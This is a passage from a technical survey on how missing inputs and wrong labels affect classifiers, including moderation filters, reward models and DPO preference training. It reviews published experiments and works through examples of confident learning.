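In the second hospital, the classifier gives every patient with a positive result a risk of 79%, although fewer than half of them are ill. Its scores add up to about 168 expected cases, but there are only 80. If doctors treat everyone with a score above 50%, they will treat 92 healthy patients, compared with 14 in the first hospital. Most of the error comes from the 800 patients whom the first hospital would never have tested. Of the 96 who test positive, only 18 are ill. Evaluating the classifier on held-out patients from the first hospital would not reveal this error, because doctors chose those patients for the test in the same way as the patients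 in the training data.

Deleting the untested patients wouldn't help, since the model would learn the same 79% and 4.5%. Multiple imputation can help if the developers know which of the untested patients were ill (hospitals often don't, which is a separate problem of missing outcomes). Among both the ill and the healthy, untested patients would test positive as often as tested ones. The developers can therefore fill in positive results for 90% of the 20 untested ill patients and 10% of the 780 untested healthy ones. The completed data match the last column, and a classifier trained on them learns 44% and 1%.

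That classifier is right for the second hospital but worse for the first, where it gives a patient with a positive result a probability of 44% instead of the correct 79%, and an untested patient 8% instead of 2.5%. Catoire and colleagues describe this as a choice between two targets: the probability given the recorded values alone, or given the recorded values and the pattern of gaps. They recommend choosing the target before building the model. Using the pattern makes predictions more accurate as long as the reasons for the gaps stay the same. If they change, the errors can outweigh the gain.

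They tested the theory on simulated data with two inputs, one of which was missing in up to 70% of records. For each of five kinds of missingness, they generated 701 pairs of training and test sets with 1,000 records in each. Separate models for each pattern of missing inputs came close to the lowest achievable error in all five cases, as did multiple imputation with missingness indicators. Multiple imputation without indicators came close only in the two cases where missingness carried no extra information about the outcome. In one of the other three cases, it matched the best predictions that ignore the pattern, and in the remaining two it did worse than that. The simulation favoured separate models, because with one incomplete input there are only two patterns and neither is likely to be rare.

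### When the gaps change after training

A classifier can lose much of its accuracy when the gaps in its inputs differ between training and use. Sharir, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Tensorial Mixture Models*, trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits with a fixed share of pixels missing at random, then tested them with other shares. A network trained with 25% of pixels missing was 98.9% accurate when the same share was missing in the test, but 32.4% accurate when 90% were missing. A network trained with 90% missing was 89.0% accurate at 90% and 97.6% accurate at 25%. Training with too many pixels missing therefore reduced accuracy far less here than training with too few. The pattern of missing pixels also mattered. When 75% of pixels were missing at scattered points, networks trained on varying shares of scattered missing pixels were 97.0% accurate, while networks trained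 on images with missing rectangles were 83.2% accurate.

Sharir and colleagues proposed a model that averages over every possible completion of the input, so it works without advance information about the pattern of gaps. In a speech recognition test, the model and an ordinary network were both 78% accurate on clean audio. With half of the audio missing, the model was 63% accurate, while the ordinary network was 34% accurate when the gaps were filled with average values and 48% accurate when they were filled by a standard audio repair method. The model's guarantee holds only if values are missing at random, so it would not cover a hospital where doctors choose whom to test based on unrecorded impressions.

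Medical developers often handle missing data differently at different stages, for example by using multiple imputation in development and a simpler method with patients. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) examined such combinations in a large simulation and a real example, and found that many common ones make predictions worse or give misleading estimates of accuracy. The remedy is to decide how the system will handle missing data in use before developing and validating it to match.

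Another option is to rely less on inputs that are often missing. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) trains decision trees with a penalty for checking a value that is missing, so a tree may learn to check a blood test only for patients who usually have one. If the gaps depend on something unrecorded, the tree can't learn which patients will have the value. If a hospital changes which patients it tests, the tree may check values that used to be available but are now missing.

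### Experiments that remove values on purpose

To compare remedies, researchers delete some values from complete data and measure what each remedy recovers. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) ran the largest such experiment here, in *Imputation for prediction*. They removed 20% or 50% of the values completely at random from 19 datasets and combined four ways of filling them in, from column averages to random forests, with three kinds of model. They ran each combination with and without indicators on ten random splits of the data, which came to about a million runs including tuning. Each model predicted a number, and they measured success by R², the share of the variation that a model explains.

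Filling in missing values more accurately improved the predictions only slightly. With half of the values missing, the best method recovered them with an R² about 0.3 higher than column averages did. For boosted trees, the strongest of the three models, that improvement raised the R² of the predictions by about 0.0075. Neural networks gained more, but their gain was rarely more than a tenth of the improvement in filling. These results are for values missing purely at random, which Le Morvan and Varoquaux chose as the most favourable case for filling in values. When they made high values more likely to go missing, the gains were even smaller. Without indicators of which values were missing, better filling even made the two strongest models slightly worse on average, probably because a model can recognise a column average as a filled-in value but can't recognise a realistic guess as one.

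Indicators generally improved predictions, even when the gaps were purely random and the indicators contained no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that an indicator lets a model make the kind of jump that the potassium example requires. They support this with an experiment that shuffled the indicators within each record, which kept the number of gaps but hid which values were missing. Shuffling made predictions worse for every model except boosted trees, which were unaffected.

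Pereira Barata (2023), in *Reliable and fair machine learning for risk assessment*, reports contrary evidence from an experiment that removed between 10% and 50% of the values at random from 22 classification datasets. The experiment compared four ways of filling in missing values without indicators against filling them with zero and adding indicators. For nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines, the version with indicators was significantly worse in 37 of 40 comparisons. For boosted trees, only 2 of 20 comparisons showed a significant difference.

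The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Le Morvan and Varoquaux added indicators to the same filled-in values, but Pereira Barata also changed how the gaps were filled, so filling them with zeros may account for some of the loss. The simpler classifiers in Pereira Barata's experiment also use the distances between records, and every uninformative column adds noise to those distances. Many of the datasets had only a few hundred records, which makes the noise more harmful. Both experiments support using indicators with boosted trees, where indicators do little harm if the gaps are random and can help a lot if the gaps are not.

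With images, simple filling does much worse. In *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) removed pixels from two standard collections of small pictures, FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Their method trains two networks against each other. One fills in the gaps, and the other sorts pictures into the real classes plus an extra class for "filled in". The first network succeeds when the second assigns a filled-in picture to a real class. The table gives the accuracy on incomplete pictures when 10% of the pictures had lost about 80% of their pixels and the rest were complete.

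| Method | Clothing | Animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with zero | 72.9% | 33.9% |
| Fill with the average | 73.6% | 33.7% |
| Realistic filling, trained separately (GAIN) | 76.7% | 39.0% |
| Filling and classifier trained together (LAC) | 75.2% | 50.7% |
| Filling and classifier trained together (SupMIWAE) | 82.1% | 44.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 81.3% | 53.8% |

Training the two steps together clearly helped. Le Morvan and colleagues had found the same in 2021 on simulated data with half of the values removed. But Liu and colleagues' main comparison includes no missingness indicators, and adding them to simple filling might close some of the gap with the newer methods. The results for zero filling depended on how many incomplete pictures the networks had trained on. For clothing, when the share of complete pictures in the training data fell from 90% to 10%, accuracy on incomplete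 pictures rose from 73% to 78%, which fits the theory that a flexible learner can learn to handle a constant fill value if it has enough examples. Accuracy on complete pictures fell from 89% to 85%.

Liu and colleagues also show how accuracy can hide a failure. In a synthetic dataset with two classes, they deleted one of the two inputs from a growing share of the records. The best achievable accuracy on incomplete records was two-thirds. As more values went missing, several simple methods got closer to that figure by assigning nearly everything to the more common class, and their accuracy on complete records fell. A classifier that does this is useless if the rarer class is the dangerous one.

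Gaps made by researchers may not resemble real ones, so Liu and colleagues also tested their method on five tables of data with natural gaps, four of them medical. On incomplete records about breast lesions, their method was 82.9% accurate and average filling was 80.9% accurate. For thyroid disease, the figures were 98.4% and 94.9%. On a hepatitis dataset, average filling scored 60% and the best method 73%, but the difference is uncertain because the dataset had only 155 patients. Le Morvan and Varoquaux describe an earlier comparison by Perez-Lebel and colleagues on large health databases, in which no method was significantly better than average filling with indicators. For tables of numbers, using average filling and indicators with boosted trees is a sensible default that takes little computation. A more elaborate method should be chosen only if it performs better on data whose gaps resemble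 those the classifier will encounter in use.

### When the missing input is the conversation

A moderation filter often lacks the conversation around a message, and most of these remedies can't supply it. Conversations have no average that could be filled in. If the dataset contains no conversations at all, a program can't learn to produce plausible ones, and an indicator for missing conversations is useless because it is 1 for every message.

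What the filter learns depends on whether it and the labellers could see the surrounding conversation. Suppose 2% of messages that read "You're dead tomorrow" are real threats. If the labellers read the conversation but the filter doesn't receive it, the best score for this message is 0.02, which is correct on average but can't identify the real threats. If the labellers didn't see the conversation either, the filter learns how often they guessed "threat". If developers later give the filter the conversation but keep those labels, training would do little to make the filter use the new input, because the labels don't depend on it.

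Short replies show the problem most clearly. *CST* (2026), which describes a tool for moderators, gives the example of "I agree." This reply supports removing someone from a group if it answers a call for the removal, but opposes the removal if it answers an objection.

In the experiments described earlier, the effect of context on people's labels varied widely. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied how context affects a classifier. They assembled about 11,000 replies, most from Reddit and some written by chatbots, each with the message it answered. Labellers first judged the replies alone, and the researchers discarded any that were unsafe by themselves. For three of the five categories, labellers then judged the remaining replies again with the preceding message. All the unsafe replies were therefore meant to be harmless out of context. In one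 example, a user asks whether suicide is the only way to end everything, and the chatbot calls it a good option.

Sun and colleagues trained the same kind of language model with and without the preceding message. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's examples that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct.

| Class of reply | F1 with context | F1 without |
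|---|---|---|
| Offends the user | 85.2 | 63.0 |
| Ignores a risk to the user's health | 77.2 | 59.2 |
| Gives unauthorised medical advice | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Agrees with a toxic statement | 94.5 | 80.9 |
| Expresses a biased opinion | 66.0 | 48.6 |
| Safe | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| Average | 84.0 | 70.6 |

Context helped in every class, but the scores without it are surprisingly high for replies that are supposed to look harmless, so the replies probably contain other clues. For medical advice and agreement with toxic statements, the researchers produced many of the labels with programs that checked the reply for advice or agreement, so a classifier could partly reproduce those labels from the reply alone. In the other three classes, which people labelled, context added 17 to 22 points.

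Giving context to a classifier that wasn't trained to use it has mixed effects. Sun and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, on the same data. Given only the reply, it had an F1 score of 11.5 for unsafe replies. Adding the preceding message raised that score to 57.7 but lowered the score for safe replies from 70.2 to 58.8. The detector was partly reacting to toxic language in the user's message, whether or not the reply endorsed it. The average of the two scores with context was 58.3, not far above the 50.8 from random guessing. Two detectors built for dialogue did only somewhat better, with averages of 59.3 and 66.5. Sun and colleagues suspect that these detectors had learned to ignore context because most unsafe replies in their training data were recognisable without it.

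*CST* notes that adding the conversation does not consistently improve classifiers of harmful content. This is compatible with the large gains Sun and colleagues found, because they selected replies whose safety depends on context. If only about 5% of the posts on a platform would get a different label in context, even perfect use of the context can add only about five percentage points to accuracy, and an imperfect classifier may lose as much when irrelevant context misleads it. An average over all posts can therefore hide a large benefit for the few that need context, so developers should report accuracy on those separately.

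It is also unclear how much of the conversation is enough. Sun and colleagues used a single preceding message. For *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), labellers of 14,604 Instagram messages saw the ten preceding messages, and pairs of labellers agreed 97.2% of the time. That doesn't show that ten messages were enough, since two people can make the same wrong guess. Also, if each labeller had marked 3% of the messages as harassment, the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.52. A better test is to vary the context for the same messages, as *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) does with messages from cybercrime communities. Three annotators interpret each message with the 20 messages before and after it, and may answer "unknown". They then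 interpret it again using the channel's whole history, search engines and other outside sources, without changing their earlier answers. If a message remains "unknown" until the last step, the nearby conversation wasn't enough to interpret it, and a filter that reads only that conversation would lack the same information.

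## Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

Most theorems about wrong labels concern simple rules or unlimited data. To see how wrong labels affect a neural network trained on a real dataset, researchers take a dataset with trusted labels, change a known share of the training labels, train a classifier, and test it on labels they left unchanged. They know which labels are wrong, so they can measure the damage directly. But they also choose the pattern of errors, and a remedy that works for one pattern can fail for another.

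In *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025) trained a classifier on about 36,000 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested it on all ten digits. For each image, the classifier lists the plausible digits, and the list should contain the right one at least 95% of the time. If no digit is plausible, the classifier abstains, as it should for the digits 6 to 9, which it has never seen. When the researchers replaced some training labels with random ones, the lists still contained the right digit at about the target rate, but the first 10% of noise sharply reduced abstention on the unfamiliar digits. The 95% target probably caused this drop. If 10% of the labels are redrawn at random from six digits, about 8% of the images labelled "3" are not threes. To accept 95% of the images with that label, the classifier has to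 accept some that look nothing like a three. This doesn't explain why abstention recovered at higher noise levels. A safety classifier could similarly lose its ability to notice unfamiliar dangers while its score on familiar ones stayed high.

### Networks memorise wrong labels, but late

Two experiments from 2017 seem to contradict each other. In one, described in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to all 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, the ten-class collection of animals and vehicles. Ordinary networks learned to reproduce every label, even though the labels followed no pattern, but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Networks that can do this can also memorise any mislabelled examples in a real dataset.

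In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, David Rolnick and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled copies of each picture to a set of handwritten digits. Networks trained on the result were still over 90% accurate on clean test labels. One random label in ten is right by chance, so each picture had on average 11 correct labels and 10 for each wrong digit, and there were enough data to detect this small difference. Using identical copies also made memorisation difficult, because a network can't learn contradictory labels for the same picture.

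The two results are compatible because networks learn some examples sooner than others, as *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) showed. Correctly labelled threes resemble one another, so early in training they push the network's weights in similar directions. Randomly mislabelled images push in many directions and largely cancel out. Once the network is confident about most of the correctly labelled images, they add little to the loss. The mislabelled images then cause most of the changes to the weights, and the network memorises them one by one.

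*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, by Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), shows both stages. The researchers took about 90,000 images from colorectal cancer slides, flipped half of the labels at random, and trained networks to sort the images into nine types of tissue. The accuracy of a network trained in the standard way peaked at 93.8% on clean test labels, then fell to 52.3% by the last few passes through the data. A developer with no clean labels can stop training when accuracy on a noisy validation set peaks, which here gave 93.0%.

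With 90% of the labels flipped, none of the methods they tried reached 25%. The share of wrong labels is almost the same as in Rolnick's experiment, but if the errors are spread evenly over eight wrong classes, the right class is no longer the most common label, because it gets only 10% of the labels while each wrong class gets about 11%.

### Human errors are harder to withstand

People confuse classes that look alike, so their labeling errors form a pattern instead of cancelling out. A network can learn this pattern as early as it learns the correct labels.

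Jiaheng Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowdworkers to relabel CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They found that the human errors depended on each image's content and reduced networks' performance more than synthetic errors that depended only on the class. Their datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, have become standard tests. For example, *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) uses them alongside three kinds of synthetic noise.

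Ma and colleagues imitated human confusion by drawing each wrong label from the classes that a trained network scored as plausible for that image. With half the labels flipped this way, the plain network's accuracy peaked at 76.6% during training, compared with 93.8% for random flips, so stopping early couldn't close the gap.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) produced wrong labels by damaging the input. Four image classifiers labelled CIFAR-10 pictures that had been blurred or given frost, fog or graininess. The errors varied with the kind of damage. The classifiers often mislabelled heavily blurred pictures as "cat" and heavily grainy ones as "frog". At similar noise rates, the spread of labels was closer to that of human labellers than in an earlier benchmark, which used weak classifiers on undamaged pictures.

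### How the main remedies work

A robust loss limits how strongly one example can affect the network. The usual logarithmic loss is −ln(s), where s is the score for the labelled class. If the network confidently and correctly rejects a wrong label, s is close to 0 and the loss is very large. The absolute error, 1 − s, never exceeds 1. With two classes, its values for the two possible labels add up to 1, so uniform noise preserves the ranking of classifiers, as it does when the loss counts errors. But the absolute error also responds weakly to hard examples with correct labels, and networks trained on it alone tend to learn too little. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) is a compromise that adds a multiple of 1 − s to the logarithmic loss.

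Co-teaching selects training examples with low losses, because networks usually fit correct labels first. It uses two networks with different starting weights. In each small batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest and passes them to the other, which learns from those alone. A network that selected its own examples would keep those that agreed with its mistakes, and the exchange reduces this risk. The networks keep every example at first, then gradually reduce the share to one minus the noise rate, which the developers must supply. If the developers believe that 20% of the labels are wrong, for example, the share falls to 80%.

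DivideMix keeps the suspect examples but treats them as unlabelled. As in co-teaching, it trains two networks, and each sorts the examples for the other. After a short period of ordinary training, the losses tend to form two overlapping groups, a low one for labels that match the network's predictions and a high one for the rest. DivideMix fits a bell curve to each group and calculates the probability that each example belongs to the low one. Examples above a threshold keep their labels. For the others, it averages the two networks' predictions to get a provisional label. It then trains on blends of two examples, with their labels blended in the same proportions, which makes individual labels harder to memorise.

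### Which gains survive

Ma and colleagues compared these remedies on the tissue images. The table shows accuracy on clean test labels, averaged over three runs, when using a noisy validation set to decide when to stop training. "Plausible flips" imitate human confusion.

| Method | 50% random flips | 20% plausible flips | 50% plausible flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.0% | 93.4% | 76.3% |
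| Robust loss (SCE) | 94.3% | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| Co-teaching | 87.7% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| DivideMix | 90.2% | 92.9% | 88.4% |
| Estimated transition matrix (VolMinNet) | 92.8% | 90.8% | 72.2% |

The robust loss scored highest in every column. Co-teaching and DivideMix did worse than plain training in the first two columns but much better in the third, where the errors were both common and plausible. Estimating a transition matrix didn't help there, as one would expect when errors depend on content. If clean test labels are used to choose when to stop training, DivideMix scores highest in all three columns instead, with 95.3%, 96.1% and 92.3%. Many published comparisons report this best-case figure, which a developer without clean labels can't count on reaching.

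The robust loss only delays memorisation. By the end of training with 50% plausible flips, its accuracy had fallen to 56%, while co-teaching was at 87% and DivideMix at 82%. A developer who can't tell when to stop training would be better off with co-teaching or DivideMix.

Results for DivideMix vary widely between studies. With about 11% of labels wrong, Islam and colleagues found that plain training was 84% to 85% accurate, co-teaching about 86%, and DivideMix only about 70%. Wei and colleagues had measured 92.6% for DivideMix on CIFAR-10N with 40% of the human labels wrong, compared with 77.7% for plain training. The pattern of errors probably can't explain such a large difference. Islam and colleagues had 22,500 pictures for each kind of damage instead of the usual 50,000. DivideMix also has many settings, and the ones they used may not have suited their data. Choosing better settings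 would again require labels that the developer can trust.

Ma and colleagues also used three medical datasets with labelling errors that arose in practice. In one, community health workers had labelled photographs of retinas, and experts later agreed on the correct labels. Existing methods performed substantially worse under real noise, and the researchers judged them inadequate for it.

Selecting low-loss examples carries two further risks in safety work. Like the error-finding software mentioned earlier, it can treat correctly labelled examples of a rare danger as errors, because networks are slow to fit rare classes. It can also do this when most examples of some kind share the same wrong label, because the correctly labelled ones then tend to have higher loss. In the school filter's data, where 55% of veiled threats were labelled "safe", co-teaching would tend to drop the 45% that were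 labelled correctly.

### Reward models: classifiers over pairs of answers

Developers of language models often train them with a reward model. Labellers see a request with two answers and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, its reward, and the difference between the two rewards determines the predicted choice:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the logarithmic loss on the recorded choices, as Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. The language model then learns to give answers with high rewards. If a labeller accidentally marks bomb-making instructions as better than a refusal, the error can affect the language model's answers.

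Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. It calculates an answer's reward from how much more likely the language model has become to give that answer since training began. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that increasing the share of flipped pairs by 10 percentage points can lower a model's win rate by 30 percentage points.

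If a share n of the pairs is flipped at random, the corrected loss from the mathematical section applies, with both error rates equal to n. Let m be the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and let L(m) be the ordinary loss. The debiased loss, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed for DPO in 2024, is

((1 − n)L(m) − nL(−m)) / (1 − 2n)

Suppose 20% of labels are flipped (n = 0.2) and the model gives the better answer a 90% chance of being preferred. With a correct label, ordinary DPO would push the two rewards apart with a strength of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The debiased loss adds n/(1 − 2n), or 0.333, to every push. A correct label now pushes with a strength of 0.433 in the right direction, and a flipped one pushes with a strength of 0.9 + 0.333 = 1.233 in the wrong direction. The average push is 0.8 × 0.433 − 0.2 × 1.233 = 0.1, the same as with clean labels.

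Matching clean training on average may not help much when a model sees each pair only a few times. The extra push never fades, so the model keeps moving towards each label, even a wrong one. An older method, cDPO, subtracts n from every push instead. With n = 0.2, it stops pushing when the labelled choice reaches a probability of 80%, and pushes the probability back down if it goes higher. This prevents overconfidence, but cDPO no longer matches clean training on average.

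Both methods assume that every pair is equally likely to be flipped. Xu and colleagues estimate a separate probability for each pair from the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is and how far apart their rewards are. A pair with an estimated probability of 50% has no effect on training, and above 50% training favors the answer labeled as worse. The estimates come from the noisy labels and the model being trained, so they can be wrong in the same way as the labels.

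### Flipping 20% of preference pairs

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) goes further by estimating during training whether each pair is correctly labelled, flipped or a tie. It calculates the reward difference m for a pair and compares it with the recent average. A value far above the average suggests a correct label, one far below suggests a flipped label, and one close to it suggests a tie. The method converts this comparison into three weights that add up to 1, and uses them to mix three losses. One pushes the model towards the label, one pushes it against the label, and one draws the two rewards together. The first 7% of training uses ordinary DPO, because the model's reward differences aren't yet very reliable. The method then phases in the mixture, mainly for pairs where one of the weights dominates.

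To test PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 30% of pairs and trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used a separate reward model to compare its answers to 80 questions with those of a model trained by DPO on the original pairs. With 20% of pairs swapped, PLC-DPO won 71% of the comparisons. ROPO, which filters out suspicious pairs, won 65%, and four other methods won between 35% and 44%. One of the four is called rDPO, a name often used for the debiased loss, but Cho and colleagues cite a paper on length bias for it, so they may not have tested that loss.

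The lead over ROPO could be due to chance. With 80 questions, a win rate of 71% has a standard error of about 5 points, and PLC-DPO's win rate was lower, at 67%, when only 5% of pairs were swapped. In a larger test with a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% of pairs swapped, PLC-DPO and ROPO tied on one dataset, and ROPO was slightly ahead on another. The two methods differed more clearly on the unswapped version of the first dataset, where ROPO won only 26% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and PLC-DPO won 50%. A developer who doesn't know how noisy the labels are has good reason to prefer a method that does little harm when they are clean.

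PLC-DPO's estimates of which pairs are flipped are far from certain. With 20% of pairs swapped, it gave the swapped pairs an average "flipped" weight of 0.47 and the others 0.20. The swaps were random, which is the easiest case. If labellers consistently prefer long, confident answers and the model has learned the same preference, PLC-DPO will treat those labels as correct.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, tested older remedies on reward models that score one answer at a time. On a safety dataset with 20% of training labels flipped, a model with plain training explained 64% of the variation in the clean test labels. Co-teaching raised this to 67% and a variant of DivideMix to 73%. Their own method, which leaves out the examples whose labels conflict most with the predicted rewards of similar answers, reached 77%. The benefit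 was smaller when they used the reward models to train language models. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, one model's safety score rose from 72.7% with plain training to 74.5%.

### Is 39% of a preference dataset wrong?

Pan and colleagues also estimated the noise in five public datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier's predictions contradict it. In HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human choices between chatbot answers, it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, or 39%. It flagged 48% of SHP, another human-labelled dataset, and 6% of UltraFeedback, which a language model had labelled.

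These figures aren't error rates. If two labels are equally common, a classifier that guesses will contradict about half of them, even if they are all correct. A figure of 39% or 48% may therefore mostly reflect how hard the choices were to predict. Labels from a language model may be easier to predict because the model applies the same standard each time, even if that standard is wrong.

HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, exactly half of Pan and colleagues' 321,600 samples, so they probably split each pair into two separate answers, one labelled as chosen and one as rejected. If so, an answer that was the better of two bad ones would look mislabelled, although the labeller chose correctly. The program would then count a missing input (the other answer) as a wrong label.

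Honest disagreement also inflates Cleanlab's estimate of the share of wrong labels. Suppose 70% of careful readers prefer a cautious answer to a detailed one, and a single reader labels each such pair. Three labels in ten will favour the detailed answer even though no reader made a mistake. A classifier trained to predict the majority's preference will disagree with those labels, and Cleanlab may flag them as errors. Pan and colleagues set their method to leave out the same share of data that Cleanlab estimates is mislabelled, so on HH-RLHF it could remove many sincere minority choices along with the errors.

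Cho and colleagues found that an independent reward model disagreed with 23% of UltraFeedback's labels in a sample of 8,000 pairs, nearly four times the share that Cleanlab had flagged as suspect. Several people would have to judge the same pairs to find out how many of the suspect labels are mistakes.

Where such judgements exist, PLC-DPO's "tie" weight tracks them only weakly, averaging 0.081 for pairs on which people agreed unanimously, 0.090 where they were split and 0.100 where most saw a tie. These differences are too small to sort individual pairs. Chittepu and colleagues propose asking labellers directly which of two preferences is stronger. Training then requires a larger reward difference for the stronger one. In a test with comparisons derived from existing scores, one version predicted the preferred answer about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best rival method. It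 was more accurate on weak preferences but less accurate on strong ones, which is a bad trade-off if the strong preferences are the ones between a dangerous answer and a safe one.

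## Finding mislabelled examples: the methods and how well they work

The remedies in the last section limit the effect of wrong labels on training but leave them in the data. Developers can also look for the wrong labels and have people correct them, in the test set as well as the training set. Few can afford to have people re-read 100,000 messages, so a program has to pick out the ones that may be mislabelled. Most such programs flag an example either because a classifier gives its label a low probability or because similar examples have a different label.

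### Confident learning on ten messages

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) is a widely used method of the first kind. Cleanlab, the program that flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, implements it.

The first step is to score every message with a filter that did not train on it, because a filter that did might have memorised the label. The developers split the data into, say, four parts, train a filter on three of them, score the fourth, and repeat until every message has a score. Here are some invented results:

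| Message | Label | Score for "threat" |
|---|---|---|
| I'm going to shoot you on Monday | threat | 0.95 |
| You're dead tomorrow | threat | 0.80 |
| People like you get what's coming to them | threat | 0.50 |
| I could kill for a pizza | threat | 0.15 |
| I'll be waiting after practice and I'm bringing a knife | safe | 0.70 |
| Coach is going to murder us | safe | 0.40 |
| This homework is killing me | safe | 0.20 |
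| He takes a long nap on Friday | safe | 0.10 |
| See you at lunch | safe | 0.05 |
| Did you finish the maths sheet? | safe | 0.05 |

The second step sets the threshold for each class to the average score for that class among the messages with that label. For "threat" this is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.15)/4 = 0.60. The score for "safe" is one minus the score for "threat", and its average over the six messages labelled "safe" is 0.75. These thresholds adapt to the filter's scores. If threats are so rare that even real ones score only about 0.3, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would never find a threat among the messages labelled "safe".

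Next, the program counts a message as truly a threat if its threat score is at least 0.60, and as truly safe if its safe score is at least 0.75. (If a message passes both thresholds, the higher score decides.) The pizza message has a safe score of 0.85, so it counts as a safe message with the label "threat". The knife message counts as a threat with the label "safe". The messages about the teacher and the coach pass neither threshold and drop out. The program then scales up each row of counts to match the number of messages with that label:

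| Label | Truly a threat | Truly safe |
|---|---|---|
| "threat" (4 messages) | 2, scaled to 2.67 | 1, scaled to 1.33 |
| "safe" (6 messages) | 1, scaled to 1.20 | 4, scaled to 4.80 |

The estimated number of wrong labels is 1.33 + 1.20, or about 2.5 in ten. The table also gives an estimate of the transition matrix. For example, 1.20 of the 3.87 threats (31%) are labelled "safe".

The last step is to rank the suspect examples. One common method subtracts the highest score for any other class from the score for the given label. The result is −0.70 for the pizza message, −0.40 for the knife message and 0 for the message to the teacher. Reviewers who check the top three will find two mistakes and one debatable case.

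They won't find the fourth problem. If "a long nap" is local slang for a beating, the message about Friday is a real threat with the wrong label, but its low score makes the label look correct.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that their method can find every label error even if the scores are imperfect. In their example, a picture of a dog is labelled "fox", and the thresholds are 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "fox". The method catches the error as long as the picture scores above 0.8 for "dog" and below 0.6 for "fox". But the proof assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, which is false when text containing slang is mislabelled more often than other text in the same class.

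### Comparing the labels of neighbours

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find wrong labels without training a classifier. An existing language model turns each message into a list of numbers, and messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The method assumes that messages with very similar lists share a true class, so if their labels differ, at least one label must be wrong.

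This is enough to estimate the transition matrix. Let t be the share of messages that are threats, and let p and q be the error rates for threats and safe messages, as before. Take a message and its two nearest neighbours. If labellers err independently and the error rates depend only on the class, the chances of seeing "threat" labels are

t(1 − p) + (1 − t)q for one given message

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)q² for two given messages

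t(1 − p)³ + (1 − t)q³ for all three

The developers count how often each pattern occurs and solve the three equations for t, p and q. With t = 10%, p = 30% and q = 1%, the shares are 7.9%, 4.9% and 3.4%. With perfect labels, all three would be 10%. The third share divided by the second is 0.70, almost exactly 1 − p, because false "threat" labels rarely occur two or three together. (A second solution swaps the two classes. Assuming that labels are right more often than wrong rules it out.)

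The estimates also determine how many labels to flag. In this example, about 11% of the "threat" labels belong to safe messages, so the program flags the 11% that agree least with their neighbours' labels.

The assumption about neighbours fails when the text lacks information needed to label it. "You're dead tomorrow" has the same neighbours whether it came from a chess player or a bully, so the method may treat a correct label as an error. Zhu and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they split the pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data into separate conversations. Their estimated transition matrix put about half of each class under each label, as random labels would. They attribute this mainly to the splitting, which Pan and colleagues probably also did with HH-RLHF.

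### Putting the suspects before human reviewers

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound. Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged example, or each one in a random sample for the two largest datasets, and chose the original label, the label suggested by confident learning, both or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the original label. On average across the datasets, 51% of the flagged examples reviewed counted as errors, ranging from 15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 90% for AudioSet (sound clips).

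For many of these "errors", the workers disagreed about the right label. In a collection of film reviews, 1,310 were flagged and 725 of those counted as errors, but a majority of workers chose the opposite label for only 173 of the 725. The other 552 had no majority. The false alarms included correctly labelled but unusual pictures, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside the cockpit. The study had no comparison group of unflagged examples, so it can't show how often five workers would reject an ordinary label.

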